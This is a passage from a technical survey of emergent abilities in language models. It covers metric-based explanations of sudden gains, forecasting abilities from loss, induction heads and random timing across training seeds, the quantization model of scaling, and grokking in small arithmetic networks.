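Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, finding that on six emergent BIG-bench tasks the loss was already improving in models that still scored no better than guessing. This supports Schaeffer's account. But they also found that on three tasks with written answers, scores still jumped under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure the overlap between an answer and a reference text.

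This reply is weaker than it looks, because those metrics are far from linear. BLEU multiplies the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a three-word answer identical to the reference scores zero. In their simulations, a small rise in errors per token also made ROUGE fall sharply.

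Abrupt gains on multiple-choice tests are harder to explain by the choice of metric. Each answer is a single choice, so errors don't compound, and Schaeffer and colleagues rely instead on the all-or-nothing grading of each question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a hidden score changes gradually with scale but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. Averaging over many questions should smooth out the resulting jumps, though, unless the model passes most of the thresholds at about the same size. Suppose the average hidden score rises from −2 to 2 as models grow, and a question counts as solved when its own score is above zero. If the questions' scores are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 1, the share solved rises from 2 to 98 percent. With a standard deviation of 4, it rises only from 31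 to 69 percent. MMLU covers subjects from law to mathematics, so its questions are unlikely to all be about equally hard for a model.

Wei and colleagues also have evidence from a continuous measure. On three multiple-choice tasks, they compared the average log-probability of the right options with that of the wrong ones. As models grew, the two moved together until a certain size and then separated, and accuracy rose substantially as they did. One of these tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy. On three tasks with written answers, the loss curve bent at the point where the score jumped. These results came from LaMDA, the same model family in which the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The two findings are compatible because a curve can bend without jumping, but a bend would still make extrapolation from the smaller models inaccurate.

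Du and colleagues (2024) proposed pretraining loss as a better measure of scale than size or computation. They trained models of different sizes on the same data and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value, then rose, even under continuous metrics. Pretraining loss could help explain why Chinchilla matched Gopher on MMLU with a quarter of the weights, since Chinchilla trained on about four times as much text. It doesn't explain why PaLM overtook larger models from other families, because their training data differed and their losses aren't directly comparable. The finding also leaves open what changes inside the model at the threshold, and whether that change is gradual or sudden.

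Wu and Lo (2024) divided multiple-choice tests by question difficulty and found that, over some range of model sizes, accuracy on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions. Overall accuracy on a test that mixes them can then stay flat while accuracy on each group changes. Suppose four models of increasing size score 30, 40, 30 and 70 percent on the easy half of a test and 20, 10, 20 and 35 percent on the hard half. Their overall scores are 25, 25, 25 and 52.5 percent, which looks like guessing followed by an abrupt gain. This explanation suits broad tests such as MMLU, where the metric explanation is weakest. It applies less well to three-digit addition, where the problems are much alike, and it doesn't explain why accuracy on easy questions falls for a while before it improves.

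Another possibility is that the larger models became better at using the prompt. Most of the early tests included a few worked examples. Krakauer and colleagues cite the argument that the supposed emergent abilities result from a predictable improvement in learning from such examples, together with training on instructions. This would explain why so many unrelated tasks improved at similar sizes. Researchers can test this by comparing scores with and without the examples. If a jump occurs only with the examples, it probably reflects the model's use of the prompt more than its knowledge of the task.

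*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary range, and presents them as evidence of a real reorganisation. Because the measures are continuous, a pass mark could not have produced the breaks. This supports the idea that a model can change suddenly, but word length isn't an ability, so the result doesn't show that the gains on BIG-bench came about in this way.

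The choice of metric therefore explains the abrupt gains on addition and other tasks with long answers quite well, and it probably explains much of the abruptness elsewhere. The gains on multiple-choice tests require an additional explanation.

### Forecasting as the practical test

Whether a curve looks sharp depends on the axes and the metric, but anyone can check a forecast against the actual result. Someone who can predict a larger model's score from smaller models doesn't need to decide whether the curve counts as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed predictions about existing models but did not forecast when a future model would acquire an ability. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

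Even if the metric explanation is right, predicting a strict score requires a very precise forecast of per-token accuracy. If an answer has 100 tokens, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.98 produces a perfect answer 13 percent of the time, and a model with probability 0.99 does so 37 percent of the time. Forecasting 0.99 when the true value is 0.98 would therefore nearly triple the predicted score.

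Another problem with multiple-choice scores is that they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and its closest rival 0.12, while a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The larger model has a much lower loss on the right answer but still chooses wrongly. If the next model gives them 0.26 and 0.25, the question suddenly counts as solved. A forecast of only the right answer's probability will miss this change. In the three tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, right and wrong options did gain log-probability together at first.

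*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports an extreme case from experiments run in January 2024. Marín tested the OPT family of open models, from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Accuracy on MMLU's mathematics questions stayed between 19 and 20 percent while the loss fell by 31 percent, from about 3.1 to 2.1. Arithmetic accuracy rose from 2.4 to 31 percent over the same range of model sizes. Marín concludes that the models learned to give wrong answers confidently and that larger models of this kind may never acquire some abilities.

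Marín's results could have a simpler explanation. If the loss refers to the correct answer and uses natural logarithms, 2.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.12, less than the 0.25 expected from an even split between four options. The models may have learned that the answer would be one of the four options without learning which. Scores below 25 percent don't necessarily reflect wrong beliefs either. Random guessing on 250 questions gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, and a model that always chose the same letter would score 20 percent if that letter were right a fifth of the time. Wei and colleagues had already found that models below about 10 billion weights did no better than chance on MMLU, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. The flat stretch that Marín calls a ceiling could therefore be the part of the curve before the rise.

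People have mistaken flat performance for a permanent limit before. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers suggested that its architecture or its training on next-word prediction might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and objective, using about eight times as much training computation.

Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast the scale at which an ability would appear before any model had reached it. They finetuned small models, giving them extra training on the task itself, and found that the ability appeared at a smaller scale the more examples they used. They fitted a curve to this shift to estimate where the ability would appear in models without finetuning. In some cases the forecast was accurate for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is useful to a developer planning the next model, but fourfold is small compared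 with the gaps of tenfold or more between models in the early reports.

More recent work has reduced the compute needed to forecast the loss, but has not solved the problem of forecasting abilities. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on a model with 268 million. Other researchers had found such small models unreliable. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these choices than larger ones. At 4 million weights, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best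 loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

This also matters for claims of emergence, because if researchers tune every model with the same modest effort, small models will tend to fall further short of their best, and large ones will appear to have improved suddenly. But Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict loss, and they warn that small errors compound in extrapolation. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of individual tasks scale reliably, and add that a careful choice of metric reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

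They therefore suggest predicting loss from size, then ability from loss. The second step relies on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, whatever their size or architecture. Du and colleagues found something similar. A researcher can then compare two designs by their loss alone, since the one with the lower loss should also be more capable. But the researcher still can't predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached, which is the case that matters most for emergence.

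### What should count as emergence

Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes three further definitions from Rogers and Luccioni. The first covers anything a model does without being explicitly trained to do it, the second covers anything it learned from its pretraining data, and the third covers changes that are both sharp and unpredictable. The first two don't involve scale or suddenness, and the second would include almost everything a newly pretrained model can do.

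*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) defines emergence as a property of a model family, task, metric and prompt taken together, which accommodates the objection that emergence depends on the metric. Three-digit addition is then emergent for GPT-3 under exact match but not under edit distance, without contradiction. This definition is useful for reporting results, but it means emergence is no longer a property of the model alone. By contrast, *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a mechanistic kind of emergence, in which large models use a qualitatively different mechanism from small models.

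Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for something closer to its use in physics. A few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, summarise a liquid's molecules well enough to predict its flow without tracking each one. By analogy, a language model would have an emergent ability only if it succeeded at a task because it had formed new, more compact internal representations. They list five typical signs: a new organisation that comes with scale, a rapid transition, compression, a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities, and generalisation to other tasks. Only some of these need be present, and they state explicitly that emergence doesn't require a discontinuity.

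On this view, a sudden rise in score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A model that memorised a large table of sums could improve suddenly without gaining an emergent ability, while a model that slowly developed a general method for carrying digits would have gained one. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish models from liquids because training adjusts every weight to fit a large body of human text. The new structure doesn't arise from simple parts alone, so they ask for an account of both the small-scale mechanism and the large-scale property it produces.

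Applying their proposal to the 67 BIG-bench tasks would require examining the models' internals, and they don't say how compact a representation must be. The variables that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B look like a good candidate for a compact representation, because they keep a word's role in the pattern and discard most of its identity. But Krakauer and colleagues are doubtful about current models. They cite Anthropic's finding that even simple responses involve "massive complexity", which is hard to reconcile with a compact description.

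## Abrupt learning of attention patterns during training

Researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training, to find out when the model acquired an ability and what changed inside it at that point. Comparing finished models can't show this. The sudden change they have studied most is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence by looking up what followed the current token earlier in the prompt.

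### How an induction head works

Suppose a prompt reads "mug fern coin mug". If the sequence is repeating, "fern" comes next. Two attention heads in different layers can together produce this prediction.

1. In an earlier layer, one head copies information from each token to the token after it. The vector for "fern" now indicates that "mug" came before it, and the vector for "coin" indicates that "fern" came before it.
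2. In a later layer, at the final "mug", a second head searches for an earlier token that came after "mug". It finds "fern".
3. The second head copies "fern" to the end of the prompt, which makes "fern" more probable as the next token.

Researchers call the second head the induction head. Since the method doesn't depend on what the tokens are, it also works on random sequences that never occurred in the training text. The method is a rule in that sense, but not a valid inference, because what followed "mug" last time may not follow it again. It needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

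### The link to learning from the prompt

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 Transformers through training to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt without changing its weights. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in both large and small models. The loss uses natural logarithms, so a difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average.

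Induction heads formed during the same short window, which was 1 or 2 percent of training for the large models. The average loss also fell faster for a while, leaving a bump in an otherwise smooth curve. Single-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

Individual predictions changed as expected. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing the name "Dursley" once it had appeared. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

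Two changes at the same time may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. An attention head scores an earlier token by means of a vector called the token's key. They altered the network so that each key could include part of the previous token's key:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of $s$, a number between 0 and 1, during training. This lets one head do what otherwise takes two. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In another experiment, the researchers removed heads from small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, nearly all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

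Their measure covers any benefit from a longer text, but in-context learning usually means picking up a task from a few worked examples. Some induction heads seem to help with that too. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues examined a head that continued random sequences as induction heads usually do. They gave the model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model had to give the number, the head directed about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the same category, even when the words were different. These are a handful of selected examples, and they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

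### Random timing in the Pythia models

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't tell how much the timing depends on chance. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia, a family of open models published with their checkpoints. They used five sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and ten seeds for each. Most checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, and the last is at step 143,000.

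In one task, the prompt contains a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model must supply. Baherwani and colleagues define the point of emergence as the first training step at which the right token is the model's most probable answer:

$$t^{*} = \min\{\,t : \arg\max_y\, p_t(y \mid x) = y^{*}\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{*}$ is the correct token, and $p_t$ gives the model's probabilities at step $t$. The researchers had only the saved checkpoints, so they took the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

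All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned the task, but at smaller sizes only some seeds did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds at every size. In one model with 410 million weights, the probability of the right token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. Probability is continuous, so a strict pass mark can't explain the jump. The change is abrupt only relative to the full length of training, because Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens and process about 2 billion between checkpoints.

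To find out what had changed, the researchers used activation patching between the first successful checkpoint and the previous one. They copied only how each attention head distributed its attention over the prompt, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. They tested the heads one by one, then patched the 16 that most raised the probability of the right token at the same time. This recovered most of the improvement. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that two heads were nearly enough for the number task. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy, as in an induction head.

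The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do nearly everything the task requires except attend to the right tokens. The method somewhat favours this result, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. They also tested whether the model could complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, and name the person who receives something in a sentence. In the last task, one head attended strongly to "John" before the ability emerged and mostly to the right name, "Mary", afterwards. Models around the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, still failed this task with most random seeds.

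All these results come from single prompts. In the number task, the same model learned to solve different prompts at different times. In the 410-million-weight model, two prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 most influential heads, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. A model may therefore learn a task prompt by prompt, using partly different heads. If so, its average score over many prompts will rise more gradually than its probability of answering any one of them correctly.

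### Why the right pattern takes so long to find

Nobody knows in advance which tokens a model should attend to in ordinary text. Baherwani and colleagues therefore trained small Transformers on two artificial tasks where the right tokens are known. In the first, the model receives 16 random bits and must produce another 16. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits, and it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Different output bits depend on different sets of three, and these sets stay fixed during training.

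The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply, each time because the model had learned one more output bit. During one such drop, two heads that had been spreading their attention almost evenly began to concentrate it on the right inputs. Artificially raising the attention scores of the right inputs from the start eliminated the flat periods, and the model learned the task almost immediately.

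The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* explains this by likening training to a search through possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose 3 inputs from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8. The number of patterns can't be the whole explanation, however, and the length of the input evidently matters too. With 32 inputs, models almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single input or on all of them. They failed even when each output depended on 2 of the 32 inputs, although there are only 496 ways to choose 2 inputs from 32, fewer than the 560 for the 3-of-16 task, which models did learn.

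The second task shows the effect of length more clearly. The model sees a row of coloured cells that changes over time, where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The pattern of attention is always the same, but a longer row has more cells the model could attend to. With rows of up to 256 cells, the models made progress, but it came later and more suddenly in longer rows. With 512 cells, none made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers again raised the scores of the correct cells, the flat period lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

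Induction heads also seem to take longer to form when contexts are long. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time grows with the square of the context length in a simplified Transformer. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that with shorter contexts, induction heads form after fewer training tokens but more training steps. Both can be true because a step with shorter contexts includes fewer tokens. Baherwani and colleagues kept the number of tokens per step constant, so their result holds whether training is measured in tokens or steps.

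Larger models may learn such patterns sooner because they have more heads, and each head is another chance to find the right pattern. Adding heads consistently improved results on both tasks. On the first task, a network with 128 heads of the smallest possible size still learned quickly. The second task needed larger heads, probably because the colouring rule varied between examples and a head had to carry more information to identify the rule.

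### Two clusters of training runs

If chance decides whether a model acquires an ability, models of the same size should fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this by training small Transformers to add numbers, with 200 seeds for each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. The models wrote their answers starting with the units and had markers for aligning the digits. At many sizes, the accuracies formed two clusters, one low and one high, with few runs in between.

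As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high. But the share of runs that got more than 20 percent of the sums right rose gradually over most of the range, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. A gradual change like this can look sudden. Suppose a successful run scores 90 percent, a failed run scores zero, and success becomes steadily more likely with size. The most common score will jump from zero to 90 percent when more than half the runs succeed.

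| Relative model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | One run at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| 8 | 75% | 67.5% | 90% |
| 16 | 95% | 85.5% | 90% |

Nothing special happens between sizes 4 and 8, although the last column appears to show a threshold there. Someone who trains one model at each size has about a two-thirds chance of seeing a single clean jump, and its location could change if they repeated the experiment. In most other cases, they would see a larger model do worse than a smaller one. Early reports of emergent abilities usually relied on one run per size, so some of their thresholds may have arisen this way.

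Exact-match scoring could exaggerate the gap between the clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure. They took the loss on the worst token of each answer and averaged it over the test problems:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i\, \ell(x_i)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test problems and $\ell(x_i)$ is the loss on token $i$. The two clusters remained under this measure, which has no cutoff that could split a smooth spread of results in two. The measure is still strict, because a single bad token determines the error on a problem.

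The task also had a real threshold in model size. None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers, and the cluster of high-scoring runs appeared suddenly at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at those sizes still failed, so a researcher who trained only one model of each size would probably overestimate the threshold.

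The training sums don't determine what a model should do with longer ones, so different seeds can learn different methods. Zhao and colleagues found the same with English questions. A model can turn "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. For "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary produces correct English. The example questions in the training data fitted both rules, although other sentences gave some indirect evidence about sentence structure. Three-layer models scored around 70 percent on sentences that separate the rules, which suggests that they applied neither consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent. Most scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

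Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and resumed training. They made 80 versions for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most of the smaller models scored near zero. With 10 percent, they split into a cluster near zero and another at 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all of them scored around 25 percent or better. The larger models consistently reached that score with 10 percent MMLU questions. The smaller models also formed two clusters in their loss on MMLU, which a statistical test for multiple peaks confirmed, while the loss on ordinary training text had a single peak.

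Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, so the two clusters mainly separate models that produce a valid answer letter from those that don't. This small skill affects questions on every subject, so it might help explain why scores on such a broad test can rise suddenly, which the choice of metric doesn't explain well. However, this explanation doesn't fully fit the early reports, because the weaker models in them scored about 25 percent, not zero.

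In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in small Transformers trained on an artificial language. Once a model had learned the language's grammar and which words could go together, it suddenly began to improve at several narrower tasks, such as putting scrambled words in order.

### How sudden gains add up to a smooth loss

A model could learn thousands of skills suddenly and still have a smooth loss curve, provided that each skill makes only a small difference. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed this idea mathematically. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequency of the $k$-th skill follows a power law:

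$$p_k \propto k^{-(a+1)}$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever the text calls for it, the loss that remains after $n$ skills is proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(a+1)} \;\approx\; \int_n^\infty k^{-(a+1)}\,dk \;=\; \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss of a model with every skill. If $a = 0.5$, a model needs four times as many skills to halve the gap between its loss and $L_\infty$, since $4^{-0.5} = 1/2$. The first skill accounts for 38 percent of the total possible reduction in loss and the thousandth for only about 0.001 percent, which is too little to see on a graph of the average loss. But induction heads help with so much text that their formation leaves a visible bump.

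If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of weights $N$, and the remaining loss falls as $N^{-a}$. The loss falls more slowly with data than with weights. If the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn from $D$ examples has a frequency proportional to $1/D$. The number of skills then grows as $D^{1/(a+1)}$, and the remaining loss falls as $D^{-a/(a+1)}$. With $a = 0.5$, halving the loss takes four times as many weights or eight times as much data, as long as the other isn't the limiting factor.

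Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly and roughly at the predicted rate. Because the tasks were built to satisfy the idea's assumptions, the result shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't establish that it explains how language models learn.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens requires several skills. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, since it can fit any gradual curve by assuming enough small skills. They also had only one run per size, and they acknowledge that some of the sudden drops could be noise.

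They tried to identify the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the weights of the smallest Pythia model. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The scaling of the loss implied that the sizes of the groups should fall with an exponent of about −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24. With an uncertainty of at least 0.2, this agrees with the theory but is not a strict test of it. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how the loss falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training.

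Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The assumption that models learn skills in a fixed order also looks too simple, because Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing varies between random seeds. Pythia models of the same size had similar losses but different abilities, which is possible if each learned a different selection of the rarer skills. Loss may then be a good guide to a model's average performance over many tasks but a poor guide to whether it can do a particular one. This limits the usefulness of forecasts that predict a specific ability from the loss.

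### From small models to larger ones

The best causal evidence about induction heads used to come from very small models, because Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their largest ones. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each of the largest models, so it is weaker evidence that several changes seemed to coincide in them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence to models with up to 3 billion weights. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance on an artificial sequence task. The 3-billion-weight model did much worse than before but still better than chance, so it may have had some other way to do part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the three models.

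The evidence about random timing doesn't cover complete training runs of large models. Baherwani and colleagues studied complete runs only for models with up to 410 million weights, and the larger Qwen2.5 models that Zhao and colleagues used had already acquired most of their knowledge before the random changes. In both studies, the largest models acquired the easiest abilities with every seed. Chance might therefore matter little for abilities that current models learn easily but still matter for the hardest ones they can learn. Testing this would require several complete training runs of a large model that differ only in their seed.

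## Grokking, the late switch from memorising to a rule

In grokking, a network first fits its training examples almost perfectly, apparently by memorising them, and only much later improves rapidly on examples it has never seen. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this in small Transformers that learned tables of arithmetic. Induction heads, by contrast, form while a model is still getting better at predicting its training text.

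### From half a table to the rest

Their best-known example is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 50 + 60 is 13, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The full table has 9,312 equations, and the network trained on a random half of them. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

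The network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training half in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, its accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000, and it needed nearly a million steps to get almost everything right. Its loss on the unseen half rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, which suggests that it was becoming more confident in wrong answers.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. On a task of combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near a training share of 25 to 30 percent, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, cutting the share from 30 to 25 percent makes the median time five to eight times as long. With larger shares, accuracy on seen and unseen equations tended to rise together. For a few formulas, including $x^3 + xy^2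 + y$ modulo 97, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and found that it adds numbers by adding angles.

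1. The network turns each number $a$ into the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, called the frequency. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. The attention heads and the small network after them combine the two inputs using the trigonometric identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

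3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score peaks at 1 when $c$ is the right remainder.

The network never has to divide, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the start. For example, 5 + 9 modulo 12 can be computed on a clock face. With $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 becomes 150 degrees and 9 becomes 270 degrees. Their cosines are −0.87 and 0, and their sines are 0.5 and −1. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is an angle of 60 degrees, or 2 on the clock.

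With one frequency, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score almost as high as 2. Adding a second frequency, $k = 5$, separates them.

| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The problem is worse modulo 113, where a single frequency would give the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

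A sum of these five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. Few circuits in language models are understood in nearly as much detail or as completely, but this network is tiny and only does addition.

### Gradual change behind a sudden score

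After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how much each earlier version of the network relied on them, using quantities they call progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the outputs, so it measures how well the rule works without the memorised answers. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network could do from memory alone.

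| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorising | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400: the circuit forms | Begins to fall | Rises | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs before the network's performance on unseen pairs improved. Memorisation probably hid this growth. The network adds together the scores from its memorising part and from the rule, and on an unseen pair the memorising part can give a high score to a wrong answer. Suppose that score is 10, and the rule's score for the right answer climbs steadily from zero. The network keeps answering wrongly until the rule's score passes 10. If this happens at about the same time for most pairs, accuracy jumps.

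The choice of metric doesn't explain this jump, because the loss on unseen pairs, a continuous measure, also dropped suddenly. The gradual change appears only when one separates the rule from the memorised answers. That requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and these can differ between networks. These progress measures are therefore useful for explaining a jump afterwards but not for forecasting one, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when it will come.

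### Why the rule displaces the memory

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, explains why a network keeps changing after it already answers every training example correctly. Larger output scores make the right answers more probable and lower the loss, but they require larger weights, which raise the penalty. If two circuits both give the right answers, the more efficient one produces the same scores with smaller weights. Training can then lower the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other.

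Grokking also requires the rule to be slower to learn than the memorised answers. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one of which also gave the right answers for unseen examples. When this better table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, the simulation showed grokking. When both strengthened equally fast, there was no delay, and when the better table was less efficient, the simulation never came to rely on it.

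In a real network, efficiency depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every example it adds, while a circuit that uses a rule can handle ten thousand examples with the same weights as a hundred. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks that could only memorise, because their training labels were random, with networks that relied almost entirely on the rule. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given output score, but the networks using the rule did not.

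There should then be a critical training set size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and below it the network should rely on the memorising circuit. To test this, Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on only part of the table. If that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero, an effect they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the drop came at the same size regardless of the strength of the weight decay.

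Ungrokking is the best evidence for their account. The smaller training set contained nothing new, and the rule still gave the right answer for every example in it. The network went back to memorising only because memorising so few examples took smaller weights than the rule did. Description length involves the same trade-off, since stating a rule shortens a description only if the rule covers enough cases. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a link between small weights and short programs for an idealised kind of network.

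Near the critical size, a network can also end up using both circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs and found at least six that improved late but only partly, one of them to 83 percent accuracy. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it. Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. The theory also doesn't explain why the rule is slower to learn, or why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

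### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can't fully explain grokking, because the famous run on division modulo 97 didn't use it. Power and colleagues left it out of that run to show how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as networks trained with most other changes to the training method.

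Later results are mixed. The networks of Nanda and colleagues didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any technique that discourages overfitting). One difference is that Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, whereas Power and colleagues normally used a random sample, which adds noise. Power and colleagues found that noise helped their networks to generalise. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete. They suggest that the training algorithm itself may slightly favour efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow.

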